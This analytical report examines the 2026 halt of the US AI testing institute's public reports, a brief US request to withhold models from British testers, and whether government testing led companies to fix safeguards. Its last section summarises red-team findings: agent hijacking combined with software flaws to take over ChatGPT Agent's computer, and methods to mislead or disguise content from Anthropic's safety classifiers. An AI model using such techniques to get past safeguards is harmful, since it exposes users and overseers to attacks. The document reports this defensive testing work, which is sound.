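| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

A clue that is equally probable under both explanations has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives no reason to favor either one, however dramatic it is. People often notice that a clue fits their explanation and forget to check whether it fits the rival just as well.

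### What stopped, and what took its place

The main source for the instruction to pause publishing is a Wall Street Journal story of 9 June based on unnamed people. According to the summary in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (Gil, 2026), officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the institute to pause its public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order. The institute was expected to keep testing models internally. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the instruction as covering reports on the capabilities of leading models.

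The institute still published some work. On 23 July, CAISI and the UK institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI's earlier public work had also dealt largely with Chinese models. It evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Senator Budd's office cited two other evaluations, from September 2025 and May 2026, as examples of the institute's value, and both were of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. Any explanation therefore has to account for why officials cut off public reports on leading models in June but a report on a Chinese model still came out six weeks later.

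The executive order that the pause was supposed to accommodate, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was signed on 2 June. Within 60 days, it created a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber-attacks and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, companies can give the government a covered model up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency lead the work. NIST, the US institute's parent, is only one of several bodies they must consult, and the order does not mention the institute.

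Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. It is not public, but several people briefed on White House meetings described it to Axios. It covers only closed models, which their developers don't let others download, and it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The government would store a model in a high-security environment during the review and log everyone who used it. Officials from various parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

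### Four explanations that can overlap

Four explanations of the halt are worth testing. No source tests them against one another, so the analysis below is new, and all its probabilities are illustrative.

1. *Secrecy.* Officials believed that detailed public reports on what the best models can do would help attackers or foreign governments.
2. *Political control.* Officials wanted to decide what the government told the public about AI, and to hold back findings that might embarrass the administration or American companies.
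3. *Loss of staff and leaders.* The institute no longer had the people to produce reports, or a director strong enough to insist on publishing them.
4. *Transfer.* Responsibility for reviewing leading models moved to the confidential framework, and separate public reports no longer had a place.

Most of these explanations can be true together. Secrecy and transfer fit especially well, because a classified process run by the NSA is an obvious way to keep results secret. Transfer is also compatible with political control, since it takes the results away from a body that used to publish them. In both combinations, transfer is the means of stopping the reports, and secrecy or control is the motive. A weakened institute might also have found it harder to resist an instruction given for any of these reasons. The same official can even have both motives, sincerely fearing hackers while also being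 relieved not to have to defend a bad test result.

This creates a problem for Bayes' rule, which distributes belief among explanations that exclude one another. Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman, who have written the most detailed guidance on using the rule in case studies, recommend treating a plausible combination as a separate explanation. Four explanations give 15 possible combinations, including each one alone, which is too many to assess with so little evidence. It is simpler to ask which was the *main* reason, meaning the one without which the reports would have continued. That works unless two reasons were each sufficient, because the reports would then have stopped even if one of the two had been absent, and neither would count as the main reason.

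### The timeline

Several dates in the timeline below come from documents in a lawsuit that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, brought against the administration for records about the framework. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) gives a chronology of the summer. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of the records it refused to release. The account of April and May comes mainly from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

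| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | White House removes the institute's new head, Collin Burns, after four days |
| 5 May | Press reports new agreements for the institute to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI |
| Later in May | Commerce Department removes its web page about those agreements |
| 24 May | Date on a draft executive order on AI security |
| 2 June | President Trump signs the executive order |
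| 9 June | Press reports the instruction to stop publishing |
| 12 June | Commerce Department gives Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive; Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 25 June | Earliest date on the withheld messages about trusted partners |
| 26 June | Senator Budd asks the White House to let the institute publish |
| 20 July | Press reports the resignation of the institute's director, Chris Fall |
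| 23 July | Joint report on Kimi K3 appears |
| 31 July | Date on the finished framework |
| 3–4 August | White House confirms that the framework exists and briefs companies |
| 13 August | Representative Khanna asks the Commerce Department about the halt |
| 1 September | Protect Democracy sues |
| 30 October | Government refuses to release any of the 30 records it found |
| 8 November | Press reports that staff have been asked to report informally to the White House |

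If transfer explains the halt, somebody must have been planning the transfer before June. The transfer explanation passes this hoop test. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that the administration might assign the testing of new models to several agencies. It also described a related plan for the Pentagon to lead the testing of AI systems used by government, which one source said predated the alarm over Mythos, Anthropic's powerful hacking model. Passing the test does not prove much, however, because an administration that wanted secrecy or control would also have planned ahead.

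### What each clue is worth

The table below rates how likely each of six clues would be if a given explanation were the main reason for the halt. The ratings are rough judgements, and none comes from a source.

| Clue | Secrecy | Political control | Loss of staff | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stop publishing | Likely | Likely | Very unlikely | Likely |
| Kimi K3 report still appears | Possible | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |
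| Framework finished but unpublished | Likely | Likely | Possible | Likely |
| Questions from Congress | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Refusal to release records | Likely | Likely | Possible | Likely |
| Staff report informally to White House | Possible | Likely | Possible | Likely |

The instruction to stop publishing is the strongest evidence against loss of staff as the cause, because an institute that could no longer publish would not need to be told to stop. Two sources also told Transformer that testing and research were continuing. The institute does have trouble recruiting, as the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House hearing in July, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But a long-standing problem does not explain a sudden change in June.

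The instruction does little to distinguish among the other three explanations. Its reported wording, a pause while the executive order was being implemented, fits transfer best. The Journal also reported that the instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons, which fits secrecy. But officials who wanted political control would also have had good reason to give the same justification.

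If the pause was meant to last only while the administration set up the framework, the reports should have resumed some time after 1 August. But in November, ABC News still described the institute as having stopped publishing its research. The halt therefore looks like a lasting policy, or at least a pause that nobody has tried to end quickly.

The Kimi K3 report is the most informative evidence about motives, though its meaning is open to argument. It came out a week after the model's release and three days after news of the director's resignation. Its charts are credited to the American institute, so the British did not do all the work. An institute too depleted to write reports would have struggled to contribute to one this quickly.

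Political control explains the report easily. It concluded that the Chinese model was well behind the best American ones, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, publicly presented it as proof of American leadership. Transfer explains it almost as well, since Moonshot was about to let anyone download Kimi K3 and the framework covers only closed models. (The finished framework is dated eight days after the report, but officials were presumably working from drafts.)

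Secrecy explains the evidence slightly less well. The text doesn't name the American models it used for comparison, but it gives their average results in a simulated attack on a company network, with the safeguards switched off. Officials who thought any public information about hacking ability was dangerous would probably have removed those numbers, but officials who were worried only about detailed reports on particular American models might have allowed them.

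A possible omission from the institute's reports on Chinese models suggests that the administration was not seeking flattering comparisons with China. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick that the institute had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its 2025 AI plan, the administration had told the institute to research these subjects and publish evaluations "as appropriate". If the administration wanted flattering comparisons, it would have little reason to hide such findings. However, the testers had a week for the Kimi K3 assessment, which covered only cyber capabilities, so they may have left this material out for lack of time.

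The executive order requires the cyber benchmarking to be classified, but not the framework. On 3 August a White House official defended not releasing the framework, saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). A day later, three sources told Axios that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

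The government's decision not to publish rules on confidentiality and the choice of partners is weak evidence for political control. It could have published them without revealing what any model can do, so the decision shows that officials preferred to keep things private. But the same group of officials may have had other reasons for withholding test reports, which was a separate decision.

Budd, a Republican, and Khanna, a Democrat, both asked about the halt. Budd's letter shows that congressional questions began in June, not in August as ABC News reported. The letters show that the halt was controversial in both parties, but they don't help explain it. Members of Congress would have asked whatever the reason was, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A detailed answer would be much more useful. Khanna requested one by 1 September and specifically asked for the justification for blocking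 the reports.

On 30 October the national cyber director's office told Protect Democracy that it was withholding 30 records, totaling 60 pages. They are the seven-page framework, a draft executive order, and 28 records, nearly all emails, notifying AI companies of the trusted partners the government has cleared. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

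For the framework and the 28 records, the government relied partly on the legal exemption for national security, which applies to classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Protect Democracy had also argued that the framework appeared to be unclassified, given what officials had said and that they had shown it to private companies. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have been imprecise.

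Either way, the refusal is weak evidence of whether secrecy or control explains the halt, since government lawyers tend to claim whatever exemptions are available. In its lawsuit, Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, its legal basis and the participants, but not for the instruction to the institute, so even full disclosure might have left the reason for the halt unknown.

In the list of withheld records, the messages about trusted partners begin on 25 June, more than five weeks before the date on the finished framework. The government was evidently already vetting early users of new models in June, so the new system was operating in practice soon after the instruction. This supports the view that the halt came about through transfer.

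The institute's informal arrangement to report to the White House, which ABC News described in November, cannot have caused an instruction given in June, but the same motive might have led to both. Some critics told the Associated Press that the institute's findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the institute more attention and money. The arrangement is somewhat more likely if the motive was control than if it was secrecy, though a White House coordinating secret tests would also want the testers nearby.

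Two earlier events fit the control explanation better than anything on the list of six. The White House removed Burns in April, partly because of its hostility to his former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer. In May the Commerce Department took down the page about testing agreements without giving a reason. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) had already reported the agreements, so removing the page did not keep them secret. Neither event involved a test result, however. The strong version of the control explanation is that officials suppressed a particular finding, but nobody has publicly identified one they disliked.

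The export controls on Anthropic's models are similarly ambiguous. They came three days after the news of the halt, and *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the government cited national security. This suggests that at least some officials were seriously worried about the models. But Transformer described the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, on which the institute's own tests had little effect.

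The transfer mainly affected authority over results, and affected testing much less. The institute kept testing, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. Some officials believed that the executive order gave a new group work the institute was already doing, according to people who spoke to the Journal.

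### One update, with different numbers

Comparing two possible motives, secrecy and political control, shows how Bayes' rule applies to this case and how much the result depends on the inputs. The comparison assumes that one of the two was the main motive and leaves out transfer, which can accompany either one.

Someone who takes the reported fears about Mythos seriously might begin by thinking secrecy twice as probable as control, which is prior odds of 2 to 1. The clue is the Kimi K3 report. Say there was a 30% chance of its appearing if officials mainly wanted secrecy, because they would probably have held back anything with American hacking scores in it. Say the chance was 60% if they mainly wanted control, because the result was flattering. Then

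posterior odds = (2 ÷ 1) × (0.3 ÷ 0.6) = 1

The two explanations are now equally probable, so belief in secrecy has fallen from 67% to 50%.

Another reader may think that secrecy applied only to individual American models. That reader would put the chance of a report on a Chinese model at 60% under secrecy too, so the clue would not change their belief in secrecy. A third may think that security officials would almost never have allowed the American scores to appear, and put that chance at 10%. The table shows the resulting belief in secrecy for these three views and three starting beliefs, with the chance under control fixed at 60%.

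| Prior odds, secrecy to control | Report 10% likely under secrecy | 30% likely | 60% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 8% | 20% | 33% |
| 2 to 1 | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| 4 to 1 | 40% | 67% | 80% |

The answers range from 8% to 80%, and none of the inputs is absurd. Anyone who claims to know the main motive from the public record is relying heavily on their prior beliefs about this administration.

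The case against loss of staff as the main reason depends much less on the numbers assumed. Suppose an instruction to stop publishing had a 5% chance of being issued if loss of staff was the main reason, and a 50% chance otherwise. A reader who began at even odds would, on learning of such an instruction, put the probability that loss of staff was the main reason at 9%. Doubling the 5% figure to 10% raises the result to 17%. Even a reader who began at 3 to 1 in favour of loss of staff and used the 10% figure would end up at 38%.

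### Objections to putting numbers on a case

The likelihoods are invented, and writing them as percentages can make guesses look like measurements. Fairfield and Charman themselves caution, in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously in qualitative research. They still think the numbers are useful for showing exactly where two scholars disagree. Here, for example, most of the disagreement about the Kimi K3 report is over whether officials were worried about hacking scores in general or only about reports on particular American models. People who argue in words make the same judgements about likelihood without stating them, which makes their disagreements harder to locate. It seems best to try a range of numbers, as in the tables above, and trust only the conclusions that hold across that range.

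Anonymous sources are a more practical worry. Strictly speaking, the evidence is that a newspaper reported an instruction, and a newspaper can be wrong. Suppose the Journal would have run such a story 80% of the time if the instruction was real and 5% of the time if it wasn't. The chance of the story is then

(0.05 × 0.8) + (0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.09 if loss of staff was the main reason

(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.43 otherwise

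The likelihood ratio against loss of staff falls from 10 to about 5. If the rate of false stories were 20%, it would fall to about 2. There is some reason to trust this report. A White House spokeswoman could easily have denied it, but instead gave the Journal a general comment about many agencies contributing to the president's AI agenda. The institute's silence on American models in the following months also fits the report.

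The number of documents that mention the instruction adds much less. Gil and Hsiao were both summarising the Journal, Budd's letter cites it, and Khanna's letter cites both the Journal and Transformer. Treating these as four or five confirmations would count the same evidence several times.

The same mistake is easy to make with clues about different events. The White House decided in August not to publish the framework and refused in October to hand it over. If each clue favoured control by 2 to 1 and they were independent, together they would favour it by 4 to 1. But a government that has decided to keep a document private will usually refuse to release it when someone sues, so the second clue adds almost nothing once we know the first. To account for this with Bayes' rule, the researcher has to ask how probable the October refusal was given the August decision. People tend to forget this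 step, and a long list of related clues then makes them far too confident.

Finally, the true explanation may not be among the four, and Bayes' rule can only compare explanations that a researcher has listed. The Journal described the executive order as a victory for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The officials who stopped the reports may have mostly wanted to win an argument over which part of government would be in charge of AI. That motive would produce nearly all the same clues, even if the officials had no strong view about secrecy or the findings.

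Better documents would help more than better numbers, especially the instruction itself and the messages between Cairncross's office and the institute in the weeks before 9 June. If they showed that officials stopped all reports on leading models before seeing any particular result, that would count strongly against the suppression of a finding. A finished report on an American model, with White House objections in the margins, would be nearly conclusive evidence of political control.

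## Seventeen days in which Britain was denied new American models

In September 2026 the office of Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the American government had tested them. The White House reportedly dropped the request about two and a half weeks later. The episode is a weak test of the claim that the UK institute's output depends on voluntary access, because few models came out in that time and the public record doesn't show when the restriction began. But it does suggest that a company's goodwill may not be enough to secure access.

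### The request and its reversal

Politico broke the story on 24 September. It cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The official reason was that American systems should be secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

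Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far, and that the company declined to comment. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and whether the company withheld anything is unclear. Neither government has published the request. The request was reportedly for a delay rather than a permanent ban, so a company could have complied and still given the British a model once American agencies had finished with it.

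On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed itself. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeats the Telegraph's account that the change followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. It also lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could test again. The September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the request may have been broader than Politico reported.

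The seventeen days are therefore the time between two newspaper stories. The restriction itself may have been longer or shorter.

### Which models fell inside the window

The table lists the OpenAI and Anthropic launches that matter most for dating the episode. A dash again marks an answer not yet found.

| Model | Released (2026) | UK test before release? | Released 24 September–11 October? |
|---|---|---|---|
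| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | – | No |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | – | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | – | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | – | Yes |

In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) interpreted the request as covering the three models of 22 September and counted it as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. But those models were already on sale when Politico's story appeared. If the companies withheld them before release, they must have received the request earlier.

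That leaves two known launches inside the window, neither of a leading model. Sonnet 5.5 was the more important, with hacking abilities comparable to those of Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026). Haiku 5.5 is a small, cheap model for high-volume work. An institute that concentrates on the most dangerous systems might have skipped both even with access.

### How an interrupted time series works

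An interrupted time series is a before-and-after comparison with many observations on each side of an event. The researcher works out the trend before the event, extends it, and checks whether the later measurements depart from it. The extended trend is an estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the event.

The repetition matters because a single measurement before a change and another after it can mislead. Connecticut cracked down on speeding at the end of 1955, and traffic deaths fell from 324 that year to 284 the next. The governor credited the crackdown. Donald Campbell and Laurence Ross, in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (1968), looked at more years and found that 1955 had been unusually bad, so deaths would probably have fallen somewhat without the crackdown. They also compared Connecticut with neighbouring states to see whether deaths had fallen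 there too.

A common version of the method fits this equation:

output = a + b × t + c × D + d × (t − T) × D

Here t is time, T is the date of the event, D is 0 before the event and 1 after it, a is the starting level, and b is the existing trend. The event's effect appears as a sudden jump, c, or a change in the trend, d. The estimate is right only if the old trend would have continued without the event, nothing else relevant changed at about the same time, and the researcher knows when the event happened and how soon it should have an effect.

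Because the restriction was later lifted, the British case could be more persuasive than an ordinary interruption. If output fell when the restriction began and recovered when it ended, any other cause would have to have started and stopped at about the same times. No source applies this design to the dispute.

### What one would measure

The number of days from a model's release to a published test measures speed, but the researcher has to decide which test counts. In April the UK institute reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had completed a simulated 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later the institute published results for a newer version, which succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before.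 Counting reports would treat this as two successes for access, although both concerned the same model family. Models that the institute never tests are a worse problem, because they have no number of days to count. Leaving them out would make the institute look fastest when it had lost access to the difficult cases.

The share of models tested before release is the measure closest to the claim. It is better than a count because companies launch more models in some months than in others. Researchers would need to decide in advance which models deserve a test, or a run of untested minor launches would look like a loss of access.

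When a company launches a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and safety tests that often describes the institute's work. The card that OpenAI published for GPT-5.5 in April has a section on British testing of its cyber safeguards, and *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes British findings on that model. But simply counting mentions would be misleading. In a summary of Haiku 5.5, Anthropic (2026) names the UK institute only as co-author of a benchmark for hidden malicious instructions. Someone who only counted mentions would record that as a British test of a model launched during the dispute.

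The measures also differ in how much they depend on a company's consent. Testing a model before release, or with its safeguards switched off, requires consent. After release, the institute can often use a model as any customer would, and it helped to assess the Chinese model Kimi K3 within a week of its launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) says that the two are the same model with different safeguards, and that Fable 5.1 is generally available. British testers could therefore have studied Mythos 5.1 in part through Fable 5.1, though Fable 5.1's safeguards would have hidden much of what they wanted to see.

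### Too few launches and too little time

Only two launches fell in the window, too few to estimate the equation above usefully. A straight line passes through any two points, so c and d would fit the data perfectly whatever had happened, and we could not tell an effect from chance.

A simpler calculation has the same difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that the institute normally tests 60% of Anthropic's models before release. The probability that it would test neither of these two by chance would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. But it may test only 20% of smaller models, which would raise the probability to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The institute would then have to miss 14 smaller models in a row before the probability fell below 5%, which would take about four months at two launches every seventeen days.

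Including more companies would help a little. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) counts releases from ten companies, which suggests about four launches in seventeen days. The reported request did not cover some of these companies, such as France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek.

Delay is an even bigger problem, because testers need a model before it launches. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before release for its own evaluation. Suppose the UK institute also needs a model two weeks before launch, and publishes its report three weeks after launch. It would then have needed Sonnet 5.5 on 14 September and Haiku 5.5 on 23 September, both before Politico's story. A company that withheld models only from 24 September to 11 October would have disrupted testing of models launching between 8 and 25 October, and the missing reports would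 have been due between 29 October and 15 November. A count of British reports published during the seventeen days would instead reflect access granted in August and early September.

### When did the restriction begin?

The refusal over Mythos 5.1 came more than three weeks before the request became public. The Financial Times reported it as the first time a major model had been kept from the UK institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If the refusal was part of the same American policy, a series that dates the restriction from 24 September counts one of the policy's effects in the "before" period and so understates the policy's importance. If Anthropic had its own reasons, moving the start to 1 September would wrongly attribute the company's decision to the White House.

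Butcher attributes the refusal to the White House order, which he dates to September. But the institute missed a testing period that ended on 1 September, so the order can explain this only if it was issued earlier. That is plausible, because in July *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) already described an administration that dictated which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

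GPT-6 Astra complicates this account, because it came out two days after Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute tested it before release. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, notes that OpenAI rated Astra's hacking abilities "critical", so Washington would hardly have ignored it as harmless. American agencies may have finished reviewing Astra in time for the UK institute to test it, or the policy may not yet have covered OpenAI.

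Anthropic had a possible motive of its own. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the company paused some external cyber evaluations after the UK institute's July accident, which mostly involved Mythos 5. METR's access doesn't rule this out, since METR was assessing the model's ability to do AI research, not its hacking. Ticong also points out that the British had been allowed to test Mythos 5 even though it was restricted to selected American organisations. Limited distribution alone therefore doesn't explain the refusal.

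The July accident could have reduced British output in another way, because the precautions the institute promised afterwards take time to set up. The institute's move to a new department could have slowed its work too. Its reports on Chinese models, which the American request did not cover, could help separate these causes from the loss of access to American models. If those reports also slowed down, the cause would more likely be inside the institute.

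The end date is also unclear, because access was already loosening for some testers before the reported reversal. Five days earlier, on 6 October, Anthropic announced that it was working with the US government to let more vetted organisations test its strongest models' cyber abilities, according to *Anthropic扩大先进AI模型访问权限，允许特定机构开展网络安全测试* (2026), on the Chinese news portal Sina.

### Interference between cases

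Most methods of comparison assume that what happens to one case does not affect the others. In 1958 the statistician David Cox set this out as a condition for experiments, and violations are called interference. Vaccination is the usual example, because vaccinating one person also protects the neighbours, so comparing that person with an unvaccinated neighbour understates the vaccine's effect.

In the access dispute, the American government's decision changed what the British institute could do. British access therefore has to be written as a function of two policies:

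British access = Y(British policy, American policy)

An ordinary comparison leaves out the second term. An analyst using one would see lower British access in September and look for a cause in Britain, such as the accident or the change of department, when the main cause may have been in Washington.

Using the American institute as a comparison group, as Campbell and Ross used neighbouring states, could make matters worse. In an invented example, each institute tests four models a quarter before release. A long American restriction then cuts the British figure to one, and raises the American figure to five because companies now have to go there first. Without the restriction both would have stayed at four, so its true effect on Britain is a loss of three. The standard calculation subtracts the American change from the British one, to remove trends that the two countries share:

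(1 − 4) − (5 − 4) = −4

This estimate overstates the loss by a third because the restriction also changed the comparison case, which was supposed to show what would have happened without the restriction.

Other European testers were in a similar position. The Next Web reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but still had no access to Mythos 5.1. A comparison that counted Britain and the EU as separate examples of lost access might be counting one American decision twice. Events in Britain can also affect American decisions and testers elsewhere. If Narayan's lobbying worked, a British minister changed American policy, and Anthropic's pause after the British accident may have reduced access for testers in other countries.

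Researchers can still make comparisons when there is interference, but it changes what they should compare. They could treat the American decision as a single event and ask why it affected some foreign testers more than others. Or they could study Britain and the United States as one connected system, which leaves them with one case.

### What follows for voluntary access

The institute cannot compel a company to provide a model before release, so it depends on voluntary access. The Mythos 5.1 refusal shows that a company can be persuaded to stop providing that access, even to a well-regarded institute. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the refusal a "worrying precedent" and said the UK institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right about capacity, being good at testing does not guarantee an institute access to models.

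The September request suggests that testing may require the agreement of the company's home government as well as the company's own. That government can object, and Britain reportedly responded by lobbying. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. His first point is fair, but the second goes beyond the evidence, because a British law would not necessarily have settled a conflict between British and American demands on an American company. The EU has legal powers over AI companies, so it is a better place to look for evidence on whether such a law would help.

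Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, predicted in September that the Mythos 5.1 refusal was "just the start of what is to come". He called any British strategy that relied on the country's AI safety institute beyond two years unserious. The reversal a month later and the safety institute's tests of OpenAI models, published in December, are slight evidence against his prediction. But his prediction was about the coming years, and neither development shows that Washington would not make the same request again.

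No published count shows that British output fell, although the delays described above mean that a fall might not have appeared until November. The timing also does not prove that Narayan's lobbying restored access. The request was only for a delay until American agencies had finished their reviews, and they may have finished. The administration's attitude to safety may also have been changing for other reasons, since two days before the reported reversal its new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents.

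## Whether government testing changed what companies did

Access to a model is of little use unless testing leads to changes. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of weaknesses that the British and American institutes had found in their products and the fixes that followed. These accounts are good evidence that government testing contributed to safer products. They don't show how many of the weaknesses the companies would have found without help, and nobody has shown that a fix prevented an attack.

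### The chain from access to less harm

An institute can claim credit for reducing harm only if seven steps happen. It gains access to a model, tests it, finds a fault and reports the fault to the company. The company repairs the fault, the institute retests the model to see whether the repair works, and fewer people are harmed as a result. Any step can fail. For example, a company may ignore a report, or its repair may stop one version of an attack but not the next.

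John Mayne, an evaluator who had worked for Canada's auditor general, developed a method for judging chains like this and called it contribution analysis. Mayne (2001), in *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis*, offered it to public managers who had to answer for results that they only partly controlled. A short guide, Mayne (2008), in *Contribution Analysis*, gives four conditions for concluding that a programme contributed to a result:

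1. There is a plausible theory of how the programme works, and at least some of the main people involved accept it.
2. Staff carried out the planned activities.
3. The expected chain of results occurred.
4. The evaluator has examined other influences, and has either shown that they made no significant difference or acknowledged their share.

This is a more modest claim than sole credit. Mayne thought that when many factors affect an outcome, it is often impossible to answer the traditional question of how far a programme caused it. He preferred to ask whether it is reasonable to conclude that the programme made a difference. Suppose an institute finds a fault that the company had missed, and the company's engineers then design a repair that the institute could not have made. The fault would still be there if either had been absent, so it makes no sense to divide the credit into shares that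 add up to 100%.

The evaluator gathers the existing evidence, decides which links in the chain are weak, and focuses the remaining work on those. *CDI@10*, from the British development research institute IDS, recommends concentrating on the points that a critical insider or a sceptical outsider would challenge.

Mayne also separated results by how much influence a programme has over them. An institute controls its tests and reports. It directly influences the company's repairs, because its staff deal with the company's engineers. Its influence on crime or terrorism is indirect, and many other things affect those. Evaluators can sometimes assume an indirect effect because earlier programmes have established it. In Mayne's example, they can assume that vaccinated people became immune. There is no comparable evidence that repairing an AI safeguard leads to fewer attacks.

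The method has a serious weakness for this question. A programme can meet the first three conditions even if the result would have happened without it, so the conclusion depends on how carefully the evaluator checks the fourth. Ton, Mayne and colleagues later explored ways to estimate roughly how large a contribution was. The application to AI institutes below and its grades are new.

### The joint tests of 2024

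The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models together and to share access to them. In August, NIST announced that the American institute had reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, under which it planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies in close collaboration with the British institute. Suggesting improvements was therefore part of the plan from the beginning, which helps meet Mayne's first condition.

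Two joint pre-release tests followed. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* dates the report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 19 November 2024 and the one on OpenAI's o1 to 18 December. These tests are good evidence for the first two links, access and testing, but the institute's summaries of them mention no repairs.

The government tests probably mattered most because they started a working relationship. Anthropic later said the collaboration began with consultations and grew into continuing access at several stages of a model's development. Both companies concluded that lasting collaboration can uncover more than a single test before a launch. If they are right, counting pre-release tests, the obvious way to compare institutes, misses much of the useful work.

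### What the companies repaired in 2025

The American institute's best-documented success concerns ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a customer's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers had early access that helped them understand the design, and they later attacked the released version. They found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and pose as the customer on other websites. The testers first thought other protections made the flaws useless, but when they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent itself, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

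The British institute began working on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025 and continued through their launches in July and August. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes and models with some safeguards removed, and let it see the reasoning of the internal models that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to make engineering fixes, some to change how it enforced its rules, and others to retrain its classifiers, the models that flag dangerous content.

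The British institute retested the safeguards after each round of repairs. According to OpenAI, the institute judged that they had become substantially stronger. By the end, defeating the whole system required sophisticated techniques, and developing such an attack triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they succeeded.

The British institute made at least six times as many reports as the American one, and OpenAI published a repair time only for the flaws the Americans found. Both institutes dealt with OpenAI in the same months, but it gave them different jobs, which could explain both differences. A software flaw that lets someone take over a computer usually has a definite repair, whereas a classifier that misses some dangerous requests can only improve gradually.

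Anthropic's case would allow a fairer comparison, because both institutes tested the same thing: Constitutional Classifiers, the company's system for catching attempts to get round a model's safeguards. They tested it on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several kinds of weakness, including ways to mislead the classifiers about the content they were checking and ways to disguise harmful material so that they didn't recognise it. The company patched some of these and, in response to one especially broad attack, restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of problem.

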